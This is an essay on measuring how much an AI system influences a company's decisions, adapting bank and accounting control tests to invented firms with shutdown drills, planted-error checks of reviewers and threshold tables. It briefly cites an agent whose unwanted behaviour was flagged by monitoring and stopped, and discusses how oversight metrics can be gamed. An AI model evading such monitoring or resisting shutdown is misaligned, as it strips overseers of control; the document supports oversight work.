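At a Paris conference on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. There is no timetable yet. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) attributes the interest in these developers to banks' growing dependence on their services.

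A bank may depend on an AI developer it has no contract with, because another supplier's software uses the developer's model. The EU criteria partly address this by requiring regulators to assess subcontractors too. A company that lists only its direct suppliers could easily miss its most important AI dependency.

Written estimates of replacement time may be too optimistic. Tarn could check them by switching its purchasing agent off for a day each quarter and counting the orders that staff fail to place. If the number rises from 50 to 200 over a year while the business stays the same size, Tarn has become more dependent on the agent, perhaps because the people who knew how to do the work have left. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of skill loss on a larger scale.

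### Who can switch it off

Influence is easier to tolerate if someone can end it. A company should know who has the authority to switch an AI system off, how long that takes and what it costs. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Technical control is of little use if the only person allowed to switch the system off would lose her bonus for doing so, or learns of the problem a week later.

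Pistillo and colleagues describe a real case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's unwanted behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, and the company ended the run two and a half hours after that. A company that tested only its alarm would have missed most of the delay, which came after the review began.

An AI system is harder to remove if removal means lost work, cancellation fees, and time for staff to learn another system. As in accounting, a right of removal counts for less if it is hard to use. If Tarn's board can switch off the purchasing agent within an hour but the company would lose $2 million of sales before it found a substitute, the board has a strong formal right that it is in a weak position to use.

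### Who is the holder?

All the legal tests are used to identify a person, company or government whose control or influence matters. That party can usually respond to a finding. An investor, for example, can sell shares, give up a veto or accept regulation. An AI system can do none of these and may have no interests to pursue. It is also unclear whether the holder of the influence would be the vendor that supplies the model, the operator that decides how to use it, or the model itself.

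An AI system's influence could reasonably be attributed to the vendor, the operator or the model itself. The vendor trains the model, and may be able to change it, raise its price or withdraw it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that an organisation chooses to use AI for a task, but others may already have made many important choices about the system. The operator writes the instructions and grants the permissions. Tarn's purchasing director could use the agent to favour a friend's company and present the result as neutral analysis. The model may also have a tendency, such as a preference for familiar suppliers, that neither the vendor nor the operator intended.

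One reply is that a company can measure an AI system's capacity to influence decisions before anyone settles whose intentions it serves. The law often considers capacity separately from intent, as with the "latent power" in *Detroit Edison*. The EU's criteria for critical suppliers don't include motives. If half of Tarn's orders stop when a system fails, they stop whether the cause is a vendor's threat, a manager's mistake or a power cut.

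The reply works well for dependence, blocked steps, access to information and difficulty of removal, which are facts about the organisation. It works less well for the conclusion that something has control, because capacity alone can't distinguish a controller from an agent in the accounting sense. An AI system that faithfully carries out its users' wishes could score highly on most of the measures and still be closer to an agent.

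It also matters whether the factors belong to the same holder. A vendor might be able to withdraw a system while a manager at Tarn controls what it recommends. Adding these powers together would exaggerate the influence of both holders, unless they were acting together. The same problem arose with Cerebras and its two customers in Abu Dhabi.

An organisation can partly separate the possible sources of an AI system's influence by experiment. Tarn could keep the same model and change the purchasing director's instructions, then keep the instructions and change the model. If the choice of suppliers changes with the instructions, the influence is mainly the director's. If it changes with the model, the influence comes from the vendor's choices or from a tendency that nobody chose. Tarn can't distinguish those two with its own tests, because the evidence is in the vendor's training records. For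 many purposes it doesn't need to, because only the vendor and the operator can change the system, so any duty to reduce its influence would have to fall on one of them.

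## A worked test of AI influence in one company

Penhale Mutual, an invented insurer, has an AI system that handles claims, prices policies and screens payments. The company makes 50,000 consequential decisions a year. A decision counts as consequential here if it commits at least $10,000, or if it grants, refuses or cancels someone's cover or claim. The system carries out 6,000 of these decisions (12 percent) without anyone's approval and recommends an answer on another 10,000. Reviewers change 200 of the recommendations, or 2 percent. Staff make the remaining 34,000 decisions without the system.

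The system also drafts 80 percent of the papers for the risk committee, the directors who monitor the main threats to the company. It can block payments, but a claims manager can release them the same day. Penhale's technology staff estimate that replacing the system would take five weeks.

### Illustrative thresholds

The Federal Reserve sorts investors by their share of the votes and allows fewer other ties as that share grows. A test for Penhale can do the same, replacing the share of votes with the share of consequential decisions that the system carries out without approval. If the system reaches a tier and meets any one condition in that tier's column, it is presumed to have significant influence, which here means that it could determine many of Penhale's consequential decisions even when its answers are wrong.

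All the thresholds below are illustrative. They show how such a test would work, and nobody has checked them against real companies.

| Condition | 5% or more of decisions without approval | 10% or more | 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a decision-making committee's papers that the system drafts | 75% or more | 50% or more | 25% or more |
| Power to block payments or contracts | Any block that staff cannot lift within a day | Same | Any block |
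| Share of its recommendations that reviewers change | Under 1% | Under 3% | Under 5% |
| Time needed to replace it | 12 weeks or more | 4 weeks or more | 1 week or more |

At 50 percent, the presumption would apply without any other condition, much as 25 percent of a class of voting shares is enough by itself in bank law.

The conditions cover drafting and advice because a system can shape decisions that people formally make. US insurance regulators have also chosen to count this kind of influence. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has been developing questions for examining insurers' use of AI. Draft minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) record that a life insurers' trade group wanted to leave out algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. The regulators kept them in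 because such algorithms still influence decisions.

At the same meeting, a software executive suggested asking insurers whether they use AI models in each part of their business, instead of how many they use. A Virginia regulator objected that this would lose too much detail. But even a count has limited value, because Penhale could truthfully report one model in its claims department without revealing how many claims that model decides.

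### Which combinations trigger the presumption

Penhale's system accounts for 12 percent of decisions, which puts it in the 10 percent tier, where it meets three of the four conditions. It drafts more than half of the risk committee's papers, reviewers change fewer than 3 percent of its recommendations, and replacing it would take more than four weeks. Its power to block payments doesn't count at this tier because staff can release blocked payments the same day. The table shows what happens if some of these facts change and the rest stay the same.

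| Decisions without approval | Change to the facts | Condition met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | None | Papers, change rate, replacement time | Presumption |
| 12% | System drafts 40% of papers | Change rate, replacement time | Presumption |
| 12% | System drafts 40% of papers, reviewers change 4% of recommendations, replacement takes three weeks | None | No presumption |
| 9% | None | Papers | Presumption |
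| 9% | System drafts 60% of papers | None | No presumption |
| 9% | System drafts 60% of papers, and staff need three days to release a payment | Blocking | Presumption |
| 4% | None | None, because the lowest tier starts at 5% | No presumption |

Penhale would have to change three parts of its business to escape the presumption at 12 percent. It could also escape it by cutting the share of decisions made without approval to less than 5 percent, and that share is the easiest figure to manipulate.

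### What would rebut it

Under bank law, the investor has to rebut a presumption of control. An AI system can't do this, so Penhale's managers would have to. The system meets three conditions, so they would need evidence on all three.

For the committee papers, an analyst could choose 12 that the system drafted and write new versions from the original records without looking at the drafts. If both versions contain the same important facts and would lead the committee to the same decisions, the system's drafting has probably not changed the committee's decisions. If four of the drafts omit a fact that would have changed a decision, the presumption should stand.

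To assess replacement time, Penhale could run a longer version of Tarn's shutdown drill, with staff doing the system's work for a week. If they keep up with urgent claims and the backlog is small enough to clear later, five weeks without the system would be expensive but tolerable.

Measuring the change rate requires evidence of how reviewers behave. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, writes that insurance regulators want real instances in which a person challenged, changed or stopped an AI output, not just a policy requiring human involvement. Penhale has 200 such instances a year. These show that reviewers sometimes disagree with the system, but not that they do so when they should.

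### Why 2 percent is ambiguous

Suppose reviewers change a recommendation only when it is wrong. Then:

change rate = error rate × detection rate

The error rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and the detection rate is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Penhale knows that the two rates multiply to 2 percent, but it doesn't know either one.

| Detection rate | Wrong recommendations out of 10,000 | Caught | Missed |
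|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 15% | 1,333 | 200 | 1,133 |

In the top row, the system is very accurate and its reviewers are excellent. In the bottom row, it makes more than six times as many mistakes and the reviewers approve most of them. Penhale's records would look identical in both cases. Asking the reviewers wouldn't establish which case is the real one, because people who defer to a system may sincerely believe they are checking it.

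### Planting 200 errors

Penhale can estimate the detection rate by giving reviewers some recommendations it knows are wrong. Its internal auditors choose 200 old cases in which the right answer is now clear, disguise the names and dates, and attach a wrong recommendation to each. They add the cases to the reviewers' ordinary work over several months. Reviewers know the company runs such checks, but not which cases are planted. The auditors make sure that no planted case leads to a real payment or a letter to a customer.

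The reviewers catch 30 of the 200, a detection rate of 15 percent. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the system is wrong on about 13 percent of its recommendations (2 ÷ 0.15), and about 1,130 wrong answers get through each year. In that case, the change rate is low mainly because the reviewers miss most errors.

With a sample of 200, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 21 percent, which puts the system's error rate between roughly 10 and 19 percent. The calculation assumes that every change corrects a real mistake. If half of the 200 changes were unnecessary, the implied error rate would be about 7 percent. An experienced claims handler could check this assumption by re-examining a sample of the changes.

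The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the auditors invent unusually subtle errors, the reviewers will look worse at catching mistakes than they are, and if the errors are absurd, the reviewers will look better. Penhale could reduce this problem by copying past errors that were revealed by complaints, appeals and lawsuits, although these leave out the mistakes that no customer challenged.

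The type of error matters as well. Suppose half of the planted recommendations are to overpay a claim and half are to wrongly refuse one, and the reviewers catch 26 of the overpayments but only 4 of the refusals. The overall rate is still 15 percent, but it does not show that the reviewers almost never overrule the system in a customer's favour. Penhale should report the two rates to its board separately.

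The errors may occur because the cases are hard, so Penhale also needs a comparison group like the one for Tarn's purchase orders. If similar reviewers who see no recommendation get 60 of the 200 cases wrong (30 percent), compared with 170 (85 percent) with the bad advice, the advice causes most of the errors. If they get 160 wrong, the advice causes very few of them, and the reviewers need better training.

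The figures of 85 and 30 percent strengthen the presumption that Penhale's managers were trying to rebut. If the reviewers had caught 180 of the 200, the implied error rate would have been 2.2 percent, and the managers could fairly say that the reviewers leave most recommendations alone because most are right. That would answer the condition on the change rate, but not the conditions on committee papers and replacement time.

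### Lowering the number without changing the decisions

Suppose Penhale wants to avoid the presumption. It sends 4,000 of the system's 6,000 unapproved decisions to a clerk, who approves them in batches of 40, usually in less than a minute and always without changes. The system now carries out only 2,000 decisions without approval, or 4 percent, which is below the lowest tier. The presumption no longer applies, although every customer gets the same answer as before.

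Investors in banks also arrange their deals around published thresholds, and according to Goodwin (2020), formal proceedings over controlling influence are rare. But an investor that sells shares to get below a threshold loses votes, whereas Penhale has given up only a few hours of a clerk's time.

Some signs of this would remain in the records. The batch approvals would have timestamps, and the change rate would fall from 2 percent to 1.4 percent because the same 200 changes would be spread over 14,000 reviewed recommendations. An auditor who looked only at that rate might conclude that the system had become more accurate.

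A better defence is to give human approval only as much credit as it earns in planted-error checks:

adjusted share = unapproved share + reviewed share × (1 − detection rate)

The result is the share of all consequential decisions in which a wrong answer from the system would probably stand. Before the change, Penhale's adjusted share was 12 + 20 × 0.85 = 29 percent. Afterwards, 4 percent of decisions are unapproved, the clerk reviews 8 percent and catches no errors, and the original reviewers still handle 20 percent. The clerk's signature therefore leaves the adjusted share unchanged, at 4 + 8 × 1 + 20 × 0.85 = 29 percent.

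The adjusted share would need its own thresholds, since it is usually much higher than the unapproved share. Penhale could also manipulate it, for example by warning reviewers when a check is about to begin. The adjusted share also would not stop Penhale from reclassifying thousands of decisions as inconsequential, or from dividing the work among three copies of the system and reporting 4 percent for each. Dividing the work is easy to prevent by counting all copies of a model together, just as the Federal Reserve treats an investor and its subsidiaries as one party. Reclassification is harder to prevent because any definition of a consequential decision will have borderline cases. The definition should therefore stay fixed from year to year, and an outsider should check a sample of the decisions that Penhale leaves out.

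### Three approaches to the same facts

Instead of using the tiers, an assessor could make an overall judgment from all the evidence, as in airline citizenship cases. The assessor would probably find significant influence at Penhale, because the reviewers miss most errors and the directors learn about the company's risks mainly from papers that the system writes. The clerk's batch approvals wouldn't change this finding, provided the assessor learned how they worked. But another assessor might give more weight to the fact that staff make two thirds of the decisions without the system and can release any payment it blocks. Penhale therefore couldn't know the result in advance.

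A test based on power, like the accounting test, would give a different answer. The activities that most affect an insurer's results include choosing which risks to insure, setting prices and investing premiums. At Penhale, directors and senior managers set the limits within which the system handles individual cases, and they can change those limits or switch it off. The system therefore lacks power in the accounting sense. It also has no financial interest of its own, and its vendor gets only a fee. The answer might change if the system could set prices for whole product lines without approval, even if it still carried out only 12 percent of all decisions.

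| Approach | Original facts | After batch approvals | If reviewers had caught 180 of 200 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Presumption | No presumption | Presumption, because of papers and replacement time |
| Overall judgment | Probably significant influence | Probably the same | Less certain |
| Power | No control | No control | No control |

The power test is hard to game, but it would miss most of what should worry Penhale's directors, because a system can cause many wrong decisions without running the company. A company can get around the tiers, and it can't predict the result of an overall judgment, so it is probably best to use the tiers every year and bring in an independent assessor when a company is close to a threshold, or when its figures improve suddenly without a matching change in its decisions.

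### The calculator everyone trusts

Penhale also has an older program that works out premiums from a table of approved prices. It calculates every premium, nobody changes its results, and replacing it would take months. If each premium counts as a consequential decision, this program raises the presumption more easily than the AI system does. But the program makes no choices, because managers chose the prices and anyone with the table and a calculator would get the same premiums.

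The best reply is to exclude a tool if people can independently check its output by applying a fixed, written rule. Insurance regulators have had a similar argument over generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique for estimating risk. According to the NAIC's minutes, its questions had previously excluded such models, and a representative of mutual insurers suggested returning to the issue. These models are a borderline case because anyone can recompute the result from the formula, but somebody had to choose the data and the variables.

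An exclusion shouldn't depend on accuracy alone. Reviewers might be right to trust an AI system that errs once in 10,000 cases, but it would still be making judgments that they can't reproduce. Calling this significant influence is fair, because the finding describes how the company makes decisions and doesn't accuse anyone of a mistake. After reviewing the evidence, the company may reasonably decide to change nothing. Penhale should also record its dependence on the premium program, because it couldn't sell policies without the program.

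### One model in forty insurers

The test can also miss influence that is spread across many companies. Suppose 40 insurers of Penhale's size use the same model, and it carries out 4 percent of each insurer's consequential decisions without approval. None of the insurers reaches the lowest tier, but the model makes 80,000 of these decisions a year across all 40. If it undervalues water damage in 5 percent of them, 4,000 customers get too little money. Each insurer has only 100 such cases among its 50,000 decisions, and might never notice a pattern.

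A regulator could solve this problem by adding up each model's decisions across all the insurers it supervises. No threshold for a single company can solve it, because a lower one would catch the 40 insurers along with hundreds of others whose systems have nothing in common. The EU's criteria for critical technology suppliers already use a similar sector-wide count, although they measure reliance on a supplier and not the number of decisions. Insurers would have to name the underlying model even when it comes inside another firm's software, and some may not know which model that is.

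Adding up the decisions across all 40 companies shows how far one flaw in the model could spread. It doesn't show that the model or its vendor controls any of those companies, since each could stop using the model. The regulator should therefore report the total separately from the findings on individual companies.

### Thresholds without known cases

The most serious objection is that nobody knows where the thresholds should be. When the Federal Reserve wrote its 2020 rule, it could draw on decades of decisions about particular investors. There is no comparable set of companies that people agree are, or are not, under an AI system's significant influence, so it is unclear whether Penhale's 12 percent is alarming or ordinary.

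The Federal Reserve's experience is a less reliable guide than it seems, because few investors have contested a finding of control in a formal proceeding. Its thresholds largely reflect what officials were willing to accept. Still, those officials had seen the investments and could watch what happened to the banks.

Companies can partly fill the gap by experiment. Penhale could choose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases at random and have reviewers decide them without seeing the system's recommendation. Suppose they refuse 12 percent of these claims, compared with 18 percent when they see the recommendation. The advice would then change the result in at least 6 of every 100 claims. The true figure could be higher, because the advice may also turn some refusals into payments, which would offset some of the added refusals. If 50 insurers ran the same experiment, researchers could learn which of the four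 conditions best predict a large effect, and then adjust the thresholds or drop a condition.

Until that evidence exists, reaching a threshold should lead to closer examination, not a penalty. The insurance regulators have been similarly cautious. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reports that 12 states began testing the NAIC's questions on insurers in March. The regulators have since renamed the document the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. The regulators planned to revise it based on the trial and consider a final version at their fall meeting.

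### Who would run it, and how often

US listed companies already divide similar work on their finances. Managers report every year on the controls that keep the accounts reliable, and at the larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. Penhale could do the same. Its managers would collect the logs and calculate the unapproved share. Its internal auditors, who don't report to the claims department, would plant the errors. An outside firm would repeat some of the calculations and check that the planted cases were realistic. The AI vendor should have no part in choosing those cases.

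The results should go to the board's audit committee in a report written by people. The system drafts the risk committee's usual papers, so if the results went there, it would be drafting the assessment of its own influence. The outside firm should also say whether it used the same model for its checks, because a model could miss its own mistakes.

Penhale could easily update the figures from its logs every quarter. Planting errors would take a little more effort. At 15 minutes each, 200 cases a year would use 50 hours of reviewers' time. Penhale could plant 50 each quarter and combine four quarters for the main estimate, since 50 cases alone would leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. It should run an extra check whenever the vendor changes the model or Penhale gives the system new permissions, because earlier results may no longer apply.

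Insurance regulators also considered how long an insurer's answers stay valid. A trade group wanted them to accept anything a company had submitted in the past 12 months. A Virginia regulator worried that old answers might no longer be relevant because companies' operations were changing so quickly. The agreed rule is that regulators may accept an earlier response if it is "still current and applicable", which is sensible for Penhale too. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, also suggested that insurers use the questions to audit themselves, whether or not they were in the trial.

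The regulators' questions wouldn't by themselves produce the test described here. They include a detailed section on high-risk systems, but each company decides which of its systems are high-risk, though regulators may ask how it decided. Penhale could call its system low-risk and avoid much of the scrutiny. Some states may go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that insurers there would also need ways to halt unauthorised AI actions. California's insurance department has asked insurers for information about their use of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

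The companies that develop the models have also committed to outside audits. A Reuters report of 4 December 2026, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes new commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce a process for introducing internal controls. These controls are meant to monitor the models' alignment and keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

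These commitments do not adopt the test described here or any other measure of how far AI systems influence a company's decisions. They are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, although her own firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements.

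The new teams and auditors could still run a test like Penhale's on the developers' own operations, where AI systems already do much of the research. They would have access to the logs and could plant flawed research proposals instead of bad insurance claims. They couldn't test the developers' customers this way, because a developer usually can't see whether anyone at an insurer reads a recommendation before approving it, so Penhale would have to commission its own test.
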